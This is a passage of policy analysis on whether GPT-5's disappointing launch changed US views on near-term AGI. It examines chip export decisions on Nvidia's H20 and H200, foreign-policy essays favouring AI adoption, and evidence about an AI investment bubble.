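Mowshowitz thought it was a mistake to conclude from one disappointing model that AGI wasn't coming soon. He accepted that progress might stall before AGI, perhaps indefinitely, but he called it crazy to claim to know that it would. He thought it even crazier to have taken near-term AGI seriously in July and ruled it out in August. He feared that the government would stop preparing for AGI. He also suspected a motive, because no longer having to worry about AGI was very convenient for people who measured the AI race by market share.

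Transformer similarly worried that the launch would give "people like Sacks" a false sense of security and make conversations about preparing for powerful AI seem less urgent.

Evidence that this was happening in Washington is thin. Dave Kasten's remark that people who barely used AI were asking him about GPT-5's failure is an anecdote about his acquaintances over one week, and he didn't say which offices they worked in or what they decided. According to the discussion, regulations prevent some people from using a particular company's model at work, and they end up knowing only the model they happened to start with at home. This could plausibly help such an impression spread, because officials in that position would have little besides news coverage to rely on.

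### What a withheld chip is worth

The case for chip export controls weakens as AGI looks more distant, so the controls are a good test of whether doubts about near-term AGI affected a decision.

A ban on chip exports to China can help the American lead at first and hurt it later. In an example with invented numbers, China under a strict ban starts with 10 percent as much AI computing power as the United States. Chinese companies have to buy Chinese chips, so the local industry grows quickly and the figure rises by 5 percentage points a year. If American companies are free to sell, China starts at 30 percent, but its chipmakers have fewer customers and the figure rises by only 2 points a year.

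| AGI arrives after | China's computing power under a ban | With sales that slow Chinese chipmaking | With sales that don't slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% of the American level | 36% | 45% |
| 12 years | 70% | 54% | 90% |

If AGI arrives in three years, banning chip exports leaves the United States with four times as much computing power as China, compared with 2.8 times if it sells the chips. If AGI takes twelve years, the ban leaves the United States worse off relative to China than selling would. The two policies break even after about six years and eight months, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 should favour the ban and someone who expects it in 2040 should favour sales, even if they agree about everything else.

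The last column drops the assumption that sales slow down Chinese chipmaking. If Beijing would build up its own industry just as fast either way, China is always 20 points better off when it can buy American chips. Restricting sales then better preserves the American lead whatever the timeline, and anyone who favours sales has to rely on other benefits, such as revenue. The dispute over chips therefore depends partly on how sales would affect Chinese industrial policy, which has nothing to do with GPT-5.

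Some evidence on that question had already emerged by August 2025, when Transformer noted reports that Beijing was encouraging companies not to use American H20 chips, and that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had tried at the authorities' encouragement to train its next model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek ran into difficulties, fell behind schedule and went back to Nvidia. Beijing seemed willing to accept delays for the sake of self-sufficiency even when American chips were available, which suggests that selling them would not slow Chinese chipmaking much.

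The case for chip controls depends on how fast AI improves as well as on when AGI arrives. If AI begins to improve itself very fast, whoever is six months ahead may stay ahead for good, but if AGI arrives soon and improves gradually, a six-month lead is an ordinary commercial advantage. Sacks's argument against takeoff would therefore weaken the case for controls even if AGI were only three years away. He didn't draw that conclusion in the post, but it follows more naturally from his argument than the claim that AGI is distant.

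### The H20, before and after GPT-5

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the Biden administration tightened the restrictions a year later to cover products that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below the limits. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce Biden's worldwide framework for chip exports, which was days from taking effect.

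Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Nvidia designed the H20 specifically to meet the limits on sales to China. The Trump administration tightened the controls once and loosened them twice before GPT-5 came out, counting its block on the chip in April and its reversal in July.

The revenue-sharing deal that followed the launch is poor evidence that disappointment with GPT-5 had made US officials less worried about chip exports, since only the 15 percent payment was new in August.

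Transformer noted reports that White House technology staff had not vetted the proposal and that some officials were considering resigning over it. If those reports are accurate, the people whose views on AGI are on record may have had little to do with the deal. Members of Congress objected on other grounds. Representative Don Bacon called it "not a good deal", Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called it a "dangerous misuse of export controls", and Representative John Moolenaar questioned whether it was legal. Trump then said he might also let Nvidia sell China a slower version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time. He described this version as "enhanced in a negative way".

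### The H200

The H200 decision is a better test because it came after GPT-5 and allowed sales of a considerably more powerful chip than the H20. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25 percent cut for the US government.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). From 15 January, the rule replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse such exports with case-by-case review, for chips up to a set performance limit. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount American customers had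 received. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of each batch, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

The limit on volume meant that China could get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of any one product. The bureau said that these conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Officials write such sentences to justify a decision to lawyers and industry, so this one should not be read as a forecast about AGI. Still, the aim is modest, and a government that expected AGI within three years would presumably want to stay well ahead.

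In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave American technological superiority and leadership in AI as its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither he nor the rule cited slower AI progress or a more distant AGI.

Others gave more ordinary explanations. Trump agreed to the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and the easing followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Huang's argument was about markets, and he was still making it in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*,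 2026). The government also stood to collect a quarter of the proceeds. Any of these would have been reason enough to allow the sales, whatever officials thought about AGI.

Commerce officials seem to have wanted the sales to go through. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In early 2026, his department also showed its proposed conditions to Nvidia, which sought comments from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the prospective buyers. An Nvidia lawyer then relayed those comments to US agencies. This account is from a congressional committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony, reported in The Straits Times's *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is not known whether Commerce adopted any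 of the suggestions. The officials seem to have been negotiating a trade arrangement, and a forecast of AI progress would have been of little use to them.

### Sales in late 2026

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a figure the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

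The main obstacle was in Beijing, where the government was restricting H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Sacks had expected this, and by mid-January a Bloomberg headline, listed in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), quoted him as saying that China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing American strategy. The restrictions weaken the case for using the sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, because chips that Beijing won't let in can't slow down Chinese chipmakers.

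Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Republic World relays reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and did not expect further sales, but she gave no reason. The administration had never approved Blackwell for China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

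The administration had tightened the rules a day or two earlier. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could often rent them in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulator's measure of chip speed. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance limit would reach it, which is a small cluster for frontier AI. The rule also requires licences for certain chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds Biden's worldwide framework.

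In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The wording is poor evidence that the administration tightened the controls because it had come to believe in superintelligence. In January the bureau had written "AI" for the same kind of hardware, and it now said it was acting because cloud computing had made existing controls easier to get around.

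There are also two strong rival explanations. Nvidia had ousted Huang the week before, after reports that he had an affair with a woman under US investigation for possible chip smuggling and possibly helping Chinese intelligence. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him, and Megaspeed, the Singapore company she led, has denied wrongdoing. The scandal removed the loudest advocate of exports and embarrassed the officials who had listened to him.

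The other explanation is a dispute inside the administration. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. Officials in Beijing also attributed the new curbs to divisions within the administration, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

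The tightening also had limits. The new restrictions were aimed mainly at renting and smuggling, and case-by-case review of the H200 came from the January rule. After returning from a trip to Asia with Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

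### What the dates can settle

In mid-August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, according to analysts, Washington had switched its focus to ensuring that American chips and models dominated the world, now that AGI was "no longer considered a risk". This is the most direct claim that a change of mind about AGI had affected policy. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the newspaper does not name any official who had made the switch.

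Mowshowitz replied that disappointment with GPT-5 could not have caused the administration's policy, because "causation doesn't run backwards in time". The administration had been pursuing market share for months, he wrote, and had made its chip deal with the United Arab Emirates before GPT-5 disappointed anyone. He added that Sacks had been saying the same things since he took the job, and that GPT-5 was "the latest talking point" and had changed nothing.

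The dates support him on the decisions he had in mind, since a launch in August can't have caused what the administration did in May and July.

His objection doesn't cover the H200, because Trump announced that decision four months after GPT-5 came out. The release could therefore have influenced the decision, and the case that it didn't has to rest on the other motives and on what officials said at the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the top score on Epoch's index in November, so Trump loosened the controls just after the evidence for a stall had weakened. This timing counts against an influence if officials were following the models closely, but less so if they had formed an impression in August and stopped paying attention, which is roughly what Mowshowitz and Transformer feared.

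The timing objection also doesn't rule out that doubts about near-term AGI influenced chip policy before GPT-5. If Sacks had held such doubts since he joined the White House, they could have shaped the decisions of May and July as well as the one in December. Approving 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies would have been harder to defend for an official who took Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029 seriously than for one who thought AGI was hype. GPT-5 may have only made existing doubts easier to express in public.

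But the policy might have shaped the belief instead. An administration that wants to sell chips has good reason to say that AGI is far off, and Mowshowitz clearly suspected this. The public record can't settle whether the skepticism was sincere, since an official who only found it convenient would have written the same post on 9 August and supported the same sales. An internal memo would be much better evidence that the belief influenced policy than anything now public, if Krishnan used it to set down his promised explanation of why imminent AGI had been proven wrong and the officials advising Trump on the H200 read it before 8 December.

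## Foreign-policy writers argue for adoption over AGI

Sacks and Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI in a few lines on X, and both worked for an administration that was selling chips. Foreign-policy writers took up the theme at greater length and without that motive. The fullest case came from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay that Foreign Affairs published in late September. Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense. He and Kahn wanted the United States to treat AI competition with China as "a marathon, not a sprint". Their argument has four premises:

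1. AGI has no agreed finish line. Researchers can't agree on what it is, so a policy of getting there first is "inherently dubious".
2. GPT-5 was a normal advance, and the best language models still have many of the flaws they had in 2022, including shallow reasoning, poor generalisation, no long-term memory and a habit of making things up.
3. AI will have its effects through diffusion, as electricity and the combustion engine did, and no single country will capture the benefits.
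4. China stresses adoption. Its AI Plus plan aims for widespread use in particular industries by 2027, and Beijing wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030.

These writers concluded that Washington should put AI adoption first. They wanted all kinds of public employees trained in AI, including how to avoid trusting its answers too much. They also wanted better computers and data systems, billions of dollars of procurement, especially at the Pentagon, and more support for a shared pool of AI infrastructure for academic researchers. They argued that a government that used AI well for maintenance, logistics and paperwork would also encourage private companies, whose pilot projects often failed.

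Horowitz and Kahn conceded that officials need not "abandon thinking about AGI". Some of the best policies for adoption, such as funding research and expanding the power supply, would also bring more advanced systems sooner. They objected only to pursuing AGI at the expense of adoption, a more moderate position than their title suggests.

It's less clear that Washington was making that trade. Their evidence of a fixation on AGI was mostly talk and proposals, including Blumenthal's hearing, the Commission's Manhattan Project and Rounds's bill. They also cited Biden's executive orders on AI, but Trump had revoked the main one on taking office. They acknowledged that the AI Action Plan avoided the term AGI, and thought its emphasis on frontier AI served the same race. But the White House had also described slow adoption as the main obstacle in the plan, two months before their essay came out,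 so it already agreed with their central recommendation.

### No agreed finish line

The complaint that AGI is poorly defined was already familiar before GPT-5. On 30 July 2025, a week before the launch, CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praised the Action Plan for leaving AGI out and called AGI "an arbitrary term". The complaint did not depend on how GPT-5 turned out. The lack of a definition would have mattered more if GPT-5 had been a triumph, because people would have argued about whether it was AGI.

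The vagueness of the term "AGI" is a good reason not to make a law or a budget depend on it, but officials can plan for specific capabilities instead. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, took this approach in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He thought it was a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AGI when existing AI was already making "spiky" breakthroughs, far ahead in some tasks and behind in others. He agreed with Horowitz and Kahn up to this point.

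But Danzig thought the matter extremely urgent. AI can automate finding and repairing software flaws, so the first country to do this can fix its own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant exploits in an opponent's. He called this advantage "significant but perishable". Even if governments drop the concept of AGI, then, they may still face many short races, each over a particular capability, and could lose several while they train their staff.

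### Electricity, engines and normal technology

Horowitz and Kahn's history of electricity runs from Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752 through Alessandro Volta's battery in 1799 to Nikola Tesla's alternating current in the late 1880s, after which most homes still waited years for power outlets. Nicholas Otto invented the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but companies around the world profited from cars, and Ford dominated the early market through better production rather than better engines. In both cases the gains went to whoever used the invention well, and the inventor's country couldn't stop others from benefiting.

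The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more general version of this argument in the spring of 2025. They consider AI a "normal technology", meaning that it may transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions change their habits, as with earlier general-purpose technologies. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard centre for research on the internet and society, quoted them in May as calling it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone. In their view, AI's effects will not arrive suddenly at some threshold, so knowing that AGI had been reached would not help a government decide what to do.

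GPT-5's disappointing performance was an occasion to restate this premise but not evidence for it, because the premise rests on how long earlier inventions took to be adopted, such as electric motors in factories. Better models don't refute it either. If hospitals, firms and armies are the bottleneck, a model ten times as capable will face the same delay. The normal-technology view would be weakened if institutions changed much faster than they did for earlier inventions, or if one organisation gained a large advantage from a new model before anybody else had adopted it.

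Electricity is an imperfect guide to AGI because an electric motor couldn't design a better motor or plan the grid. Horowitz and Kahn describe the takeoff argument fairly, including the fear that an AGI could improve itself and lock out competitors, but all their historical examples are technologies that couldn't improve themselves. To answer the argument, they would need to show that AI research has bottlenecks that a capable AI couldn't remove, such as slow experiments or scarce chips.

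The other difficulty is that AI can do harm without being widely adopted. An economy grows richer from AI only if millions of people use it, but a small team with an excellent tool for breaking into networks could do serious damage by itself. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) calls an American lead over China of three to six months "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That's plausible for a system that thousands of soldiers must learn to use and commanders must learn to trust, but much less plausible for a tool used by a cyber unit of fifty people.

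### China's AI Plus plan

Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu relied more heavily on China's example. In *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, which the New York Times published on 19 August 2025, they worried that American companies were so taken with AGI that they were alienating the public and neglecting what existing AI could do. They wrote that China was "far less concerned" with surpassing human intelligence. Its companies were putting AI into the superapp WeChat, hospitals, electric cars and home appliances, and villages were holding competitions among farmers to improve AI tools for the harvest. They thought this explained why the Chinese public was more optimistic about AI.

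AI Plus, which China started in 2024, is the official side of this effort. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on Substack, gives its targets as 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Such figures mean little without a definition of adoption. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, thought that diffusion in China might matter more in 2026 than innovation at the frontier, but warned that it was harder to measure.

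CSET replied to Schmidt and to a similar op-ed by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. Its researchers agreed that the American focus on large language models was distracting companies from practical applications, and that China was ahead in diffusion. But they wrote that China had "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and was backing several routes to it, including large models, brain-inspired AI, hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI that learns from acting in the physical world.

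Embodied AI complicates the contrast between adoption and AGI. Several leading Chinese scientists consider it the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because machines working in the physical world can collect unlimited data and learn from it continuously. If they are right, putting robots in Chinese warehouses both spreads AI through the economy and advances AGI research. This objection applies less to Horowitz and Kahn than to Schmidt and Xu, because Horowitz and Kahn acknowledged that China was also investing in AGI and claimed only that its emphasis was elsewhere.

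China may also not have chosen its emphasis on applications freely. Schmidt himself said in September 2025 that American chip restrictions had slowed China's AGI ambitions while its companies excelled at applications, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025). A country that can't buy enough chips for the largest training runs has good reason to focus on using smaller models well, whatever it thinks about AGI. China's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that AGI is distant, and GPT-5, as an American product, isn't evidence about Chinese strategy.

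### The part that depends on GPT-5

Horowitz and Kahn's argument also depended on timing, because AGI could be three years away even if its definition was vague, diffusion was slow and China had an adoption plan. They wrote that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent, and they based their advice on AI competition being more likely to "span a generation" than to last only a few more years.

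GPT-5 was evidence for Horowitz and Kahn's claim about superintelligence. Their list of flaws that had persisted since 2022 would have been wrong if the new model had kept learning after its training and stopped making things up, but GPT-5 did neither.

A normal advance in 2025 was also compatible with AGI in 2029, so it doesn't show that the race will last a generation. Listing the flaws that remain also doesn't show how serious each one still is. METR's time horizon had grown many times over since GPT-4, even though all of these flaws were still present to some degree. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, published in the same journal's November issue, Buchanan and Collins (2025) instead stressed that American models were outperforming doctorate-level scientists on hard questions in physics and chemistry.

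Horowitz and Kahn could also defend the marathon view by arguing that AI's effects will take a generation to arrive even if AGI comes soon. This argument relies only on the premise about diffusion, so better models wouldn't refute it. But they would also have to answer the objections about takeoff and about small teams doing great harm, and GPT-5 provides no evidence against either.

The writers also argued that GPT-5's reception had led some of AGI's biggest proponents to temper their enthusiasm, including Altman, who said in August that AGI was "not a useful concept". His remark is poor evidence of a change, because around the time of Trump's inauguration he was already calling AGI a sloppy term while expecting it within Trump's presidency.

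Earlier in 2025, Schmidt had written in the Wall Street Journal that AI as capable as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. In July he said on a podcast that the AI revolution would need another 92 gigawatts of power, or about 92 nuclear power stations, as Fortune (2025) reported. A month later he and Xu wrote that it was "uncertain how soon" AGI could be achieved and that science had no clear path to it.

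The dates fit Horowitz and Kahn's account, but there are other explanations. To explain their doubts about current methods, Schmidt and Xu cited the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which was five months old. They also described watching families gasp at demonstrations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in late July. The trip could have changed Schmidt's emphasis before GPT-5 was released. He may not have changed his forecast much, because a person can think AGI is likely by 2030 and still think that Silicon Valley neglects everything else.

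### What had rested on AGI being near

On the day the Schmidt and Xu essay appeared, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) explained in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* why it mattered that Schmidt in particular had written it. Farrell thought Schmidt had done more than anyone to shape a "New Washington Consensus", which held that competition between the United States and China is everything, that AGI is just around the corner, that whoever gets there first will probably win, and that America's great advantage is its hold over the chips needed to train powerful AI.

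Together these claims justify strict chip controls. The controls cost American companies sales, damage relations with China, and encourage other countries to escape American leverage. Farrell guessed that the idea of a self-improving system mattered most, because a country that owned one could dismiss those losses as trivial. If the bet on AGI was bad, he wrote, the consensus lost much of its rationale.

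For an article in WIRED, Graham Webster interviewed people who had served in the Biden administration. Several said that concern about AI reaching an inflection point was among the reasons for the chip controls, and some officials had believed that AGI or a self-improving system could be "just over the technical horizon". The interviews suggest that this belief influenced the policy, as O'Shaughnessy had feared. Retrospective interviews are imperfect evidence, but these are better evidence that beliefs about AGI affected a decision than the speeches and bills that Horowitz and Kahn collected. Their essay doesn't discuss chip controls, the policy whose justification would weaken most if AGI was far away.

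Farrell's scheme also shows how much the adoption writers kept. Horowitz and Kahn, like Schmidt and Xu, still treat rivalry with China as the reason to act. All four give up the belief that AGI is imminent, and Horowitz and Kahn also reject the idea that the first country to build it wins everything. They still see a race, but one over the use of AI. Farrell went further and thought America was losing its technological leverage anyway, because China had chokepoints of its own, such as rare earths. He had doubted AGI since at least January 2025 and did not mention GPT-5.

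### How small a chance is small enough to ignore

Jon Lindsay, who teaches at Georgia Tech, was more skeptical about AGI itself than any of them. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a November 2025 essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero" (Lindsay, 2025). He didn't mention GPT-5 either.

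Lindsay compares talk of AGI to prophecy about the end of the world, and finds contradictions in Henry Kissinger's last book, co-written with Schmidt. Its chapter on security describes AI as both a key determinant of world order and an indiscriminately destabilising force. In logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay thinks AGI stories can support whatever policy the teller wants. He also sees motives for telling them, since AI companies would benefit from rules that hold back smaller competitors, and defence contractors from the threat of a Chinese victory. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

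These are reasons to distrust particular people and books, but they don't make AGI unlikely, because companies also exaggerate products that work. Lindsay's more substantial argument, borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers "don't give a damn". Soldiers observe a situation, make sense of it, decide and act. Machines can help them observe and act, and AI can fill in missing data, but Lindsay argues that the goals and values behind a judgement are still human, as they were in the Bronze Age.

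He may well be right about command in war. But he defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in all areas of cognition, a much more demanding standard than matching them at most cognitive work. An AI that cared about nothing could still write software, design a pathogen or find a way into a power grid, and a government would have to prepare for that even if the AI could not lead an army.

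Lindsay also gives only partial support to people who want faster adoption. The dangers he takes seriously include overconfidence in automation, wars that leaders start because they expect too much of AI, and officers who can no longer think without it. Horowitz and Kahn would answer with training, including on over-reliance, but Lindsay is warning about adoption as much as about AGI.

His estimate matters because "unlikely" and "approximately zero" have different consequences for policy. Suppose that a government can spend C on preparation, that being unprepared when AGI arrives would cost the country L, and that preparation would prevent a fraction r of that loss. If p is the chance of AGI arriving in the period the government is planning for, preparation is worth the money when

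p × r × L > C

If L is $2 trillion, r is 10 percent and C is $10 billion (all invented figures), preparation pays once the chance of AGI is above 5 percent. A crash programme to build AGI first might cost $500 billion and be worth $1 trillion if AGI arrived in the period, so it would pay only above 50 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 15 percent should fund the preparation and refuse the crash programme, and could still agree with Horowitz and Kahn that imminent superintelligence is unlikely. Their argument is a good reason to reject a Manhattan Project for AGI but a weak one to reject modest preparation. Lindsay's argument is a reason to reject both, but only if he is right that the chance is close to zero.

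The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows L, and a large enough guess will justify almost anything. Preparation may also be useless if nobody can say what it's for. The reasoning is most reliable for measures that are fairly cheap and useful anyway, such as testing frontier models, protecting them from theft and hiring technical staff. An agency that wants to adopt AI needs many of these measures too.

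### Planning for more than one future

Horowitz also co-edited *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that the research organisation RAND published in the same month as his essay. It includes Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

The most developed case for planning in this way came from Jake Sullivan, whom Farrell had named as a believer in the consensus. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser when the administration imposed its chip controls. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, another Foreign Affairs essay, in January 2026. They called it "tempting but dangerous" to bet everything on a single story about AI. They asked whether progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for an extended period, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing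 to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and they worked out a policy for each.

Sullivan and Feldman now treated three of the claims that Farrell had listed as a consensus as open questions. This is some evidence that the skeptics' doubts had reached people who once planned around AGI, although the two didn't adopt the skeptics' answer. They thought adoption and diffusion deserve priority over unlimited spending on moonshots if AI levels off, but that Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing.

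Their scheme also shows why China's preference for adoption doesn't settle whether the United States can neglect AGI. In one of their worlds, superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy while China concentrates on other things. The United States then develops it alone and has to decide how to use its lead, and China probably starts racing to build it almost immediately. Horowitz and Kahn's premise about China would be correct in that world, but neglecting AGI would still be a serious mistake.

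Sullivan and Feldman think some investments make sense in most of the eight worlds, including computing power, energy, basic research, talent, advanced manufacturing and alliances. To that extent, a government can pursue adoption and prepare for AGI together, as Horowitz and Kahn's concession implies. Chip controls are harder to hedge because different worlds call for different policies, and an official deciding on an export licence has to choose between them. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as officials can enforce them in the arms-race world, but consider them essentially useless in a world where rivals catch up easily because China has good chips of its own.

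### Horowitz in 2026

Horowitz restated his position in January 2026 as one of six CFR fellows who contributed to *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He described AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and the combustion engine, a comparison he and Kahn had also made in September. He did not think AI was about to reach superintelligence, which he considered unlikely, or that it was a bubble about to expose an industry without substance. He proposed "adoption" as the AI word of the year and complained that the Pentagon was still mostly experimenting. He did not mention GPT-5 this time, and his argument did not depend on it.

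By February he and Kahn had moved on to a consequence of adoption in their next article, "Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation", which appears in a list of CFR publications. Others kept making the original case. In April an essay in Asia Times argued that America's real danger was winning on "speculative breakthroughs" while falling behind in applying AI across the economy.

Chris McGuire, another of the six CFR fellows, thought by contrast that the same months showed AI might be entering a takeoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an even chance of completing software tasks that took experts nearly five hours, up from about two minutes for AI two years earlier. He expected that before the end of 2026, systems would be able to do a week's work on their own. By 19 November 2026, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article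 in the trade publication Defense One, that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. None of this contradicts what Horowitz wrote about 2026, but it casts more doubt on the idea that the race will last a generation.

McGuire and Horowitz differed less on chips than in their forecasts. McGuire thought the H200 sales could add two to three years' worth of growth to China's computing power in 2026 alone. Horowitz doubted that superintelligence was coming, but he also had misgivings about selling China the chips. He called the effect of the sales an open question, but said he would bet on their helping Chinese companies compete at the frontier rather than weakening China's incentive to invest in its own industry.

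## The AI bubble as an argument about AGI

Horowitz dismissed the AI bubble in January 2026. The idea had entered the debate over near-term AGI the previous August, when Sam Altman's comments on it were widely quoted. On 14 August 2025, a week after the GPT-5 launch, he told reporters at a private dinner that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, as they had been about the internet in the 1990s. He expected "someone" to lose a "phenomenal amount of money", according to Ars Technica's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?* He was talking about start-ups, and Fortune (2025) reported that he called the valuations of some companies with three employees "insane". Technology shares fell the following week. Another Fortune (2025) article pointed out that traders had applied the remark to listed companies, which Altman wasn't discussing.

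Altman also called AI "the most important thing to happen in a very long time", according to TMTPost's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Warns of AI Bubble Amid Soaring Industry Investment* (2025), and predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. The company was negotiating a share sale that would value it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion a few months earlier. His warning was some evidence of a bubble, but not that AGI was distant. He had a financial reason to keep quiet about a bubble, although he may not have minded if investors started to doubt OpenAI's smaller competitors.

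### The 95 percent

Four days after the dinner, Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune that nearly all corporate AI pilots were stalling. Her source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a study by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. The study reported that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95 percent of organisations were "getting zero return".

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Estrada gave different numbers, including 150 interviews. None of these was a random sample of companies, so the 95 percent figure is a rough impression, and no margin of error can be calculated for it.

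The standard for success was a measurable effect on profit and loss. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the researchers as writing that 5 percent of pilots were "extracting millions in value" while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L impact". This test is demanding because a company counts as a failure if it never measured the effect, or if its staff finish their paperwork an hour earlier but sell nothing more.

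According to the study, 60 percent of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a business task, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into production. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore got a tool into use, and most of the 95 percent never ran one, so the figure also doesn't mean that 95 percent of pilots failed. The study found that staff at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions (Fortune, 2025).

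The part most relevant to AGI was the researchers' explanation, a "learning gap". Most of the tools didn't remember feedback or adapt to the company using them. Horowitz and Kahn listed the same weakness, and an AI that can't learn a job is some way from matching people at most cognitive work. But Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had an interest in a diagnosis that called for better agents. The study also dates from July 2025, so it describes how companies used older models and can't show that GPT-5 was a disappointment or that progress had slowed.

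### The official warnings

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, concluded in October 2025 that the risk of a "sharp market correction" had increased. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), share prices looked stretched on a number of measures, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. Reuters' *Markets face 'sharp correction' if mood sours on AI or Fed freedom* (2025) reported that on some measures American valuations were close to those at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, made a similar comparison the day the Bank published its warning.

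By December 2025 the Bank of England thought American share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble (Commons, 2025, *BOE Sees Increased Financial Stability Risks*). In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which coordinates the world's central banks, compared the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com crash. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a pattern in which a real breakthrough attracts more capital than commercial returns can justify, and a recession follows.

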